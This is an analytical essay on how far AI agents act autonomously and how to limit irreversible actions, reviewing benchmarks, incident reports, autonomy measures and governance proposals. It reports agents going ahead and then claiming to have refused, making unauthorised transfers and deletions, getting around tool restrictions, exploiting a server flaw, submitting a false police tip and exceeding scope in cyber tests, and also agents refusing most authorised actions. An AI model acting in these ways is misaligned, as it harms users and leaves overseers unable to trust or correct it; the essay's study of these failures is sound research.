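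An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. If the task calls for a change, a program checks whether the agent made it, and a second model judges whether the agent refuses or asks for clarification in its closing message. To pass the version where it should stop, the agent has to hold back and tell the user that it is refusing or needs clarification.

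The two best models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, handled 59.5% and 59.4% of the pairs correctly. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and stopped correctly in 65.4% of the others, while Opus completed 76.5% and stopped correctly in 79.0%. Opus was the only model that did better at stopping than at acting. All 17 models averaged 80.6% for acting and 59.1% for stopping.

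Models stopped correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and in 61.8% of the tasks that asked only for information. Liu and colleagues conclude that irreversible side effects don't affect how carefully the models behave. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because it groups tasks by whether they change anything, and some changes are easy to undo.

In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped, it went ahead and then claimed to have refused. Of these, 98 were on tasks that called for a change, about 4% of the runs on such tasks. The rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Both models made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. A user who reads only the final message of such a run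 may think nothing happened.

The scores make some of the other failures look more serious than they are. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it didn't tell the user it was stopping, but it also took no forbidden action, so the user lost nothing.

The tests have limits. A model wrote the tasks, although three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and each rated at least 94% of them well designed. Each model tried each task only once. Stopping was the right choice in half of the tasks, much more often than in ordinary work.

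### Why agents go ahead

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that developers reward agents for proceeding when they shouldn't, and call the result compliance bias. They trace it to three sources. In training, human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task. In testing, many benchmarks check only the final result, so an agent that correctly guesses a customer number scores the same as one that looks it up. Some web-agent graders give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks the user's credit card. Once a product is on sale, its maker tracks how many tasks the agent completes and how many turns it needs, and every question adds a turn.

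The incentives are real, but the evidence that they cause the behaviour is indirect, since the paper doesn't compare agents trained under different scoring rules. Its tests also found the opposite fault. Without special instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out about 70% of the actions the user had explicitly authorised. The paper counts this as a second form of compliance bias, but a term that covers both faults is too broad to explain much.

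Its proposed remedy is informed abstention, a pause that blocks the next tool call and includes a statement of what is missing. The pause leads to a question, a limited check or a handover to a person. The harness enforces it, so the agent can't decide to skip it. Before each call, the harness checks that the required inputs are present and the system is in the expected state. A separate model then reads the conversation and decides whether the user has authorised the action.

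The tests used 144 simulated scenarios about staff records and computer servers. In 120 of them the agent should have stopped, and in 24 it should have gone ahead. Each cell below gives the share of the 120 in which it stopped, followed by the share of the 24 in which it went ahead:

| Model | No safety instructions | Instructions in the prompt | Check in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
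| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

When told to be careful, GPT-4o carried out only one of the 24 authorised actions. The same instructions made Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly better at both stopping and carrying out authorised actions, so a developer can't predict their effect without testing it. The harness check gave the best result for stopping with all seven models in the study. Because there were only 24 authorised scenarios, each one changes the share of authorised actions carried out by about four percentage points.

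The scenarios also suit the check because they contain the kinds of gap it is meant to detect. In the shop, it would find all the required inputs and a database in the expected state. It might prompt the employee to approve the deletion, but it wouldn't flag the subscriptions unless someone had set it to look for them.

### The cost of needless questions

The main objection to agents that stop and ask is that most of their questions may be unnecessary. Each one delays the work and tires the person answering it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian accept that refusing legitimate requests is a real failure, but say developers can adjust how readily the check stops an agent.

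That helps less than it seems to because, as with auto mode's classifier, most stops are needless when mistakes are rare. If ten of every 1,000 deletions should be stopped, Claude Opus 4.6 with the harness check would stop nine of them but also fail to carry out about 206 of the 990 that should go ahead. That is about 23 needless stops for each useful one, and the employee might be too tired to read a useful question by the time it arrived.

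A developer can limit mandatory pauses to actions that are hard to undo, and can also have the agent look for the answer before asking a person. Searching the other tables for the 412 customer numbers takes a moment and interrupts nobody. If the agent finds nothing, it has one less reason to ask. If it finds the 38 subscriptions, it can ask the employee about a specific problem that deserves their attention.

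### Actions beyond the task

Agents also do things nobody asked for, and in these cases they should stop when the task is done. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested programming agents for 11 kinds of violation on tasks such as writing a function, deleting a file or running a test. The most striking figure, 98.5%, is for agents that failed to read files they needed or read others unnecessarily, which does no damage by itself.

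The six kinds that bear most on exceeding a task vary widely in seriousness:

| What the agent did | Highest rate for any agent | Highest rate for Claude Code | Seriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped files it needed, or read unnecessary ones | 98.5% | 73.5% | No direct damage, but can lead to mistakes |
| Created extra files | 79% | 79% | Mostly clutter, such as test scripts |
| Changed code or comments it should have left alone | 59% | 30% | Trivial for a comment, possibly serious for working code |
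| Changed the computing environment unnecessarily | 53% | 28% | Ranges from installing a package to switching versions of the project |
| Changed unrelated files | 30% | 8.5% | Can break a working program |
| Deleted files without being asked | 24% | 12% | Destructive if no copy exists |

The 59% comes from tasks in which the agent had to write a function, and it counts only changes to the text that describes the function. The other five kinds are invalid code, altered surroundings of a function, altered function definitions, wasted computing resources and failure to do the task. They matter to programmers but provide little evidence about irreversible harm.

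The 24% for deletions comes from GPT-5 in a harness called smolagents, on tasks that involved deleting or moving files. In one type of task, the agent had to find and remove a file that didn't belong, and agents sometimes removed the wrong one because they hadn't checked which files the program used. This resembles the shop's mistake, since the user wanted a deletion and the agent chose the wrong target. On tasks that only involved writing, running or testing code, the rate of unrequested deletions never exceeded 3.5%.

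Do and colleagues also tried to reduce the violations, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding rules to the prompt barely changed the average rate, which went from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in a second harness, OpenHands. Giving the agent only the rules and narrow tools that suited each task cut the averages to 6.1% in smolagents and 12.3% in OpenHands.

For deletions alone, the advantage of narrower tools is less clear. In OpenHands, the deletion rate fell from 7.0% to 4.5% with the rules and to 4.4% with the full method. In smolagents, it rose from 3.3% to 5.0% with the rules but fell to 2.5% with the full method. The OpenHands agents could still delete files through the shell, so the narrow tools didn't limit what they could do. The models tested all date from 2025, so these rates may be out of date.

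### When models meet a restriction

An agent that meets a restriction should normally stop and report it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude did not. In some, it got around limits on its own web tool or reached data that required a fee or an access token. In others, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

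An agent can stay within the wording of a restriction and still do something irreversible. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. The model claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained none. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms in general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

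The sender can't take back a tip that the police have read, so sending it is irreversible, like sending the shop's email. But a model could easily treat submitting the form as permitted, because it deletes nothing. The police flagged the tip as spam and did not investigate it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

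More serious cases occurred in cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases, so the 21% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

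The model may behave this way because it mistakes the real world for part of the exercise. Anthropic tested this explanation on an earlier incident by editing the record of the run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. In some of the incidents, however, the models did try to stop the task. Anthropic considers such offensive actions unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

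### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic's models have become much less destructive in the company's own tests, though not with every release. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a failure rate of 0.8% for Mythos Preview in one test, compared with 25.0% for the older Opus 4.5. In a harder test, where the model continued from a beginning that the testers had supplied, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's results differed so much between the two tests that neither figure can serve as its general rate of destructive actions.

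Mythos 5, the next model, did not continue the trend. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic rated the model slightly behind Mythos Preview in overall behaviour and about level with Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

Such actions seem to be rare in use. In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported problem actions in fewer than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored, and found that the actions were aimed at finishing the user's task. But in long sessions of 100 responses each, a rate just under 0.01% could still mean a problem in almost one session in 100. The count also leaves out any that the monitoring missed. Mythos Preview's rate for getting around restrictions was also below 0.01%, so these figures can't show whether the later model improved.

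Liu and colleagues' tests compared successive generations of models. Correct stopping improved by 22 percentage points in the Gemini family and 13 in the Claude family, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at completing tasks and worse at stopping. Each test paired a normal task with a version that required stopping. Counting only the pairs whose normal task it could complete, GPT-5 stopped correctly in 66.5% of the versions that required it. The later GPT-5.5 scored 59.8% on the same measure. Newer models are therefore not reliably better at stopping, even when they are more capable. The comparisons end before Anthropic's current models, which the company announced in November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

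Better recognition of danger may not be enough to make agents stop. In tests by Liu and colleagues, when the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the decisive information. Anthropic found signs in the internal activity of Mythos 5 that the model recognises its destructive actions as transgressive while it takes them. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, some models often went ahead despite an explicit warning. For such models, the harness has to block the action.

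## Measuring how much autonomy agents have

How often the harness has to step in depends on how often agents take consequential actions with nobody watching. Researchers estimate this in four main ways, which would give very different results for the shop's agent:

| Measure | What it counts | Result for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | The tools, limits and checkpoints in the program that runs the agent | Database, payment and mail tools, with no approval step |
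| Time horizon | The length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete | The same figure as for any other agent with that model |
| Running time | How long the agent works before it stops or a person interrupts it | Perhaps two minutes |
| Labels on tool calls | The risk, reversibility and oversight of each call | Five calls, one or two of them irreversible |

### Inspecting the code

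Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score an agent's autonomy by reading its code, without running it. They developed the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and tried it on ten AutoGen applications. Their taxonomy separates impact, meaning what the agent can do and where, from oversight, meaning how people direct and monitor it. The last column shows how many of the ten applications they placed at each level:

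| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications (lower / middle / higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 |
| Impact: environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | An isolated container | The internet and the local computer | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Oversight: orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible, but with a limit | No limit | 2 / 5 / 3 |
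| Oversight: human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 |
| Oversight: observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 |

Most of the scoring relies on a few settings. For example, an application gets the highest score for "human in the loop" if its code sets `human_input_mode` to `NEVER`. The method therefore takes little effort, and an assessor can use it before an agent has had a chance to do damage.

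Three researchers scored the applications. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on actions was only 0.30, because developers add their own tools and a reviewer has to work out what each one does. This is a serious weakness for judging irreversible harm, which depends mainly on the actions available to the agent.

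The attributes also don't combine well into a single number. If the three levels counted as 1, 2 and 3 points, the application GPT-Academic would get 12 and AutoTx 11. The scores are close, but GPT-Academic can run any code on the user's computer and always consults the user, while AutoTx has preset tools in a container and never consults the user. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore uses one scale for who controls the agent and another for what it can reach. Reversibility belongs on the second scale, since requiring approval for the shop's email wouldn't make the email easier to recall.

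*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that the harness enforces some checkpoints, while others exist only as instructions. A skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job, can remove a checkpoint that isn't enforced. It can also steer the agent around an enforced one, for example with an instruction to add `--force` to a command.

A checkpoint in the code may also provide little oversight in practice. In two of the ten applications, one agent consults the user, but the agents that carry out the work never do. An approval prompt also counts the same in a code inspection whether the user studies it or approves a dangerous command, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

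### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs each model six times on each one, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

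p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

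Horizons this long are hard to measure precisely. METR warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and the update added longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

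METR says that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can act autonomously. People often mistake it for the time an agent can safely work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a week of human work might take an agent a day.

A success rate of 50% is also far too low a standard for an action that nobody can undo. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of eight hours. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of under a minute. These last two figures extrapolate well beyond what the data support, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks. Not every failure causes harm, either, since an agent can fail a test just by giving up. But the example shows that a 40-hour horizon is weak evidence of reliability on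 a short, dangerous step.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, most of which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own research work, its agents completed without help 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours or a little less, compared with a work week on METR's tasks.

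The gap looks even wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from general benchmark scores that the best model in September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes. METR did not measure the 26.7-hour horizon itself, and the internal horizons would be too short if some of the companies' tasks were impossible. Even so, anyone deciding how long to leave an agent alone should rely on results from similar work, not on the benchmark figure.

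### How long agents actually run

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the model starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

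It then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Both explanations imply that running time depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what. It also depends on the model's speed, because a faster model can take more actions in the same 45 minutes.

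Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping when a new model came out. It also cited METR's estimate of a nearly five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledged that these two figures aren't directly comparable, and the difference is large enough to undermine the argument. METR's horizon measures how long tasks take people, and an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. The smooth growth does suggest that users' habits and the product matter as well as the model, but it doesn't show that longer turns would be safe.

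People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

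Experienced users may well supervise Claude carefully, but their interruption rate is weak evidence of it. If their turns are longer, they could interrupt a larger share of turns while interrupting less often per action. Anthropic also notes that they may simply attempt harder tasks. It found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

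Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches. These figures don't measure whether it asks at the right moments.

Newer data suggest a much larger change. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, reports that across all Claude Code usage, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default. The article doesn't define an interruption or give the times in minutes, so it would be wrong to multiply February's 45 minutes by nine.

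Removing permission prompts could produce a ninefold increase in the average time between stops without any change in the model. Suppose an agent used to stop 90 times a day, 80 of them to request permission. Without those requests, it would stop ten times. This is still an increase in autonomy, because the agent decides more by itself. Whether risk also increases depends on whether the classifier catches as many bad actions as the people who used to answer the prompts.

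Some agent runs now last all night. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck about an agent that worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. Someone could still reject all three, so this seven-hour unsupervised run may be less dangerous than two minutes of access to the shop's mail server.

### A million tool calls

To study what agents do outside its own products, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies use its models. Claude read each call with its context and labelled it:

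- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

The 73% is an upper bound. When Anthropic checked samples by hand, Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, for instance when the agent was only moderating a user's message. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, outside the data Anthropic can see. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

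Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 8,000 irreversible calls had a person involved. If the share was the same as for all calls, about 2,200 had no one involved, but the true number could be anywhere from zero to 8,000. That number matters more for this subject than either percentage alone.

The label for irreversibility is uncertain too. For example, a backup may exist that the call's context doesn't mention. Errors also matter more when a category is rare. If Claude wrongly labelled one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would account for 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points. If it missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be twice the share it correctly identified. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its researchers couldn't read the customers' calls.

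Claude also rated the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 and 7.6. Some of the riskiest groups were probably security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades in its data were real.

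All of these calls come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default in Claude Code. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of them, and programmers can undo many of the resulting changes with version control. The share of irreversible calls could rise as agents take on more work in sales, finance and customer service, even if the models don't change.

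Sampling individual calls also gives the most weight to agents that make the most calls. Suppose one agent edits and tests code in 500 reversible calls, while another answers a customer in five calls, the last of which sends an email. Half of the agents did something irreversible, but only 0.2% of the calls (one in 505) were irreversible.

### From single calls to whole sessions

A share of 0.8% sounds negligible, but agents make many calls. If each call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible and the calls are independent, the chance that a session of 200 calls contains at least one is

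1 − (1 − 0.008)^200 ≈ 80%.

The average session would contain 1.6 irreversible actions, and there would be an 80% chance that a session includes at least one, for which a check afterwards would come too late. The chance of harm is not 80%, because most of these actions would be ones the user wanted.

In reality the calls aren't independent. Irreversible calls cluster in some sessions and are absent from others because agents do different jobs. They also depend on what came earlier in the session, since an agent typically prepares something for many steps and then sends or publishes it once. The table shows four ways to spread the same 1,600 irreversible calls over 1,000 sessions of 200 calls each, so the overall share is always 0.8%.

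| How the irreversible calls are spread | Sessions with at least one |
|---|---|
| Every session ends by publishing something, in one or two calls | 100% |
| Every call has the same independent chance, 0.8% | 80% |
| Half the sessions have none; in the others, each call has a 1.6% chance | 48% |
| Nine in ten sessions have none; in the others, each call has an 8% chance | 10% |

Differences between sessions always bring the figure below 80%, while a regular final step raises it. Anthropic can't tell from its data which pattern is closest to what actually happens, because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

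The result also depends on what counts as one call. If the shop's agent notifies all 412 customers in one bulk call, one of its five calls is irreversible, or 20% (assuming the shop can restore the deleted records). If it sends each email separately, 412 of its 416 calls are irreversible, or 99%, although the customers receive the same emails. Mistakes are also not independent, since all 38 wrong emails come from one faulty query.

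### What a better measure would need

A better measure would start with whole sessions, which companies that run their own harness can already record. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026. For agents built by other companies, whoever runs the harness would have to supply the records. When an agent passes work to agents in other organisations, the operator that coordinates them is the natural one to supply the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* already makes that operator responsible for coherent oversight across the chain.

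The measure would also have to include severity, so that sending a meeting reminder counts less than losing a database. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to score agents in finance and similar fields, rates the greatest harm an error could cause from 1 to 10 and assigns each tool to one of four severity classes. It rates autonomy from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. At level 3, the logs are reviewed daily, which is too late to stop the shop's email, so for that action level 3 is no safer than level 5.

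For irreversible actions, it matters whether a review can still change the outcome. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking the user only after such an action as notification, not control. It adds that oversight requires meaningful alternatives, so a prompt doesn't help much if the user can only accept the action or abandon the whole job.

These requirements can be combined into one figure per session. For each irreversible action i, let Lᵢ be the possible loss and kᵢ the catch rate of any check beforehand, as in the formula for approval gates. The session's exposure is then the sum

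Σ Lᵢ(1 − kᵢ).

Even a careful review has a catch rate (k) of zero if it comes after the action. Suppose one agent sends 50 meeting reminders that nobody checks, each with a possible loss of $1. Another makes one $10,000 payment after approval by a person with the same 13.6% catch rate as Anthropic's testers. The exposure is $50 for the reminders and $8,640 for the payment. Counting irreversible calls made without a person involved would reverse the ranking, with 50 for the first agent and zero for the second.

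Estimating k is the hard part because the catch rate varies by prompt and task. Exposure also leaves out the agent's error rate, which a company would need to predict its losses.

Finally, the measure has to account for people who supervise several agents at once, because measuring each session separately would make every session seem to have an attentive supervisor. The Nuro engineer usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when needed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers also often run several at once. If a person spends five minutes with each agent in turn, each agent runs unwatched for 15 minutes between visits when there are four agents, and for 55 minutes when there are twelve.

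The agents also share one supervisor's limited attention. Four agents that each send 25 requests would send 100 in total, twice the largest reviewer capacity in Turan's simulation (50 approvals), although each alone would use only half of that capacity. Exposure should therefore be added up for each supervisor as well as each session, using a catch rate measured while that person is supervising all the agents.

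## Proposed limits on autonomy

Even an accurate measure of exposure wouldn't determine how much autonomy to allow. Some researchers think nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Others would restrict particular actions or certify each agent. Anthropic wants rules to protect people's ability to intervene without prescribing how. Governments have adopted parts of these proposals, but mostly as advice that a business like the shop is free to ignore.

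### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue from three premises:

1. Risks to people grow as users give up control. An agent that chooses a tool can choose the wrong one, an agent that takes many steps can build on its own errors, and an agent without fixed limits can end up far from anything its users wanted.
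2. An agent that is free to write and run any code could override human control, which makes some of the worst harms possible.
3. Agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which it defines as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints".

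The first premise comes from a review of research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. Mitchell and colleagues sorted the benefits and harms by the value at stake, such as accuracy or privacy, and reasoned about how each changes with autonomy, so the premise is a considered judgement rather than a measurement. They also found that some benefits grow with autonomy, because a more autonomous agent needs less guidance. Rising risk alone therefore doesn't show that the harms of full autonomy outweigh its benefits, and the conclusion depends heavily on the third premise.

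An agent confined to reversible actions tests the argument well. Suppose a programming agent may write and run any code, but only in a closed container that has no network connection or secrets and that its owner can restore at any time. This agent isn't fully autonomous by the definition above, because the container is a predefined constraint. But Mitchell and colleagues also give a five-level scale whose top level, "fully autonomous agent", covers any model that creates and runs new code. On that scale, the conclusion would rule out this agent, although the second premise hardly applies to it.

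The shop's agent is the opposite case. It writes no programs and uses only tools that people chose for it, which puts it one level below the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, among the agents they would allow. Yet it can delete 412 records and send an email that nobody can take back. The scale ranks agents by who controls the program, which is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do.

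A defender of the ban could reply that containers fail. OpenAI's models bypassed their isolation in July 2026, and nobody can list in advance everything that arbitrary code might do. That is a good reason for caution, but it supports a narrower rule than a ban, which is that an agent shouldn't run its own code where only its own judgement limits the effects.

### Approval for irreversible actions

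A rule about actions would cover the shop's agent because it depends on what a step does, not on who wrote the code. Under this rule, the agent could take routine steps freely, but a person would have to approve irreversible ones. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI had already included human approval for some actions in their published practices for governing agentic systems.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. Under this rule, the shop's agent could run its query and edit the settings file without asking, but would need approval for the refunds, a permanent deletion and the email.

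IMDA includes a case study of Dayos, a business software company that sorted its own IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Accounting updates, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
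| 3 | 10% | Changes to live systems, security or permissions | Nothing |

Dayos describes every action in tier 1 as reversible, which seems optimistic. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, an auditor can withdraw the access later but can't undo the disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access in R3 (hard to recover), and Dayos itself puts permission changes in tier 3. It isn't obvious how those differ from granting an access request.

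Approvals can also last too long. In Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, according to IMDA. Permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or a command, although shell commands are often harder to undo than file edits. Tencent partly makes up for this by requiring fresh approval when a later command looks suspicious.

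CyberScoop reports that joint guidance from several governments' cybersecurity agencies makes system designers, not the agent, responsible for deciding which actions need approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian similarly want a policy tied to specific tools, so that approval doesn't depend on how the model interprets the wording of a request. But the agent's maker can't know whether the shop has a working backup, so the shop has to make part of the decision itself.

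### Harm from many small steps

Serious harm can also build up from steps that are each reversible, so a rule that is applied to each action separately may never stop the agent.

Suppose the shop's agent tidies up customer addresses and gets ten wrong each day. The database keeps old versions for 30 days, so every edit is reversible when the agent makes it, and none needs approval. If nobody notices until day 60, the correct versions of about 300 addresses are gone.

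One reversible step can also make a later one irreversible. On Monday, the agent pauses the nightly backup to speed up another job, and it can easily undo the pause. On Friday, it overwrites that week's orders. Normally the shop could restore most of them from the backup, but now no copy exists. A harness that gives each tool a fixed label would let both steps through. It would catch the overwrite only if it checked for a current backup first.

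Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Xie and colleagues (2025) on a related problem, in which individually safe tool calls cause harm in sequence because no step checks whether the previous one succeeded.

Supporters of action-based limits can answer much of this by applying the limits to totals. If the harness required a review after every 100 changed addresses, a person would see the errors on day 10, while every old version still existed. A person has to review reversible changes while they can still be undone. The harness should also require approval for any change to backups, logs or permissions, since reversing other actions may depend on them.

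Limits on totals work less well for combinations of actions that nobody thought of. For these, IMDA recommends requiring human approval when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. That may help, but a harmful sequence can be made up of ordinary steps. In an example from IMDA, a wrong stock figure leads an agent to reorder far too much. A cap on daily orders would limit that loss even if every order looked normal.

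### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a limit for each agent as a whole. An autonomy certificate would be a digital document stating the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The process would work as follows:

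1. The developer gives the issuer a working agent to test and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
2. The issuer runs its own private tests.
3. If the results support the case, the issuer grants the certificate. Otherwise, it asks for a new version of the agent or the case.
4. The developer renews the certificate whenever the agent's specifications or environment change, with a quicker procedure for minor updates.

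Other developers, and other agents, could read the certificate before working with the agent.

Feng and colleagues suggest gathering evidence through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches the required success rate, it counts as L5. If it doesn't, a standby user gives it more help in each round, starting with approvals and then advice, until it succeeds. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

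This test could be misleading because it finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, while the certificate is supposed to state the most freedom the agent will take. An agent that deletes records without ever asking, and often deletes the wrong ones, would fail the first round because of its mistakes, so it would not be rated L5 even though it acts like an L5 agent. The issuer's private tests could correct for this by recording every consequential action the agent takes without asking.

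Certificates would also be hard to keep valid. A Claude Code user can switch from manual approval to bypass mode in a moment, and connecting a new mail tool changes the agent's specifications. Certification is more practical for a company that locks its agents' settings centrally.

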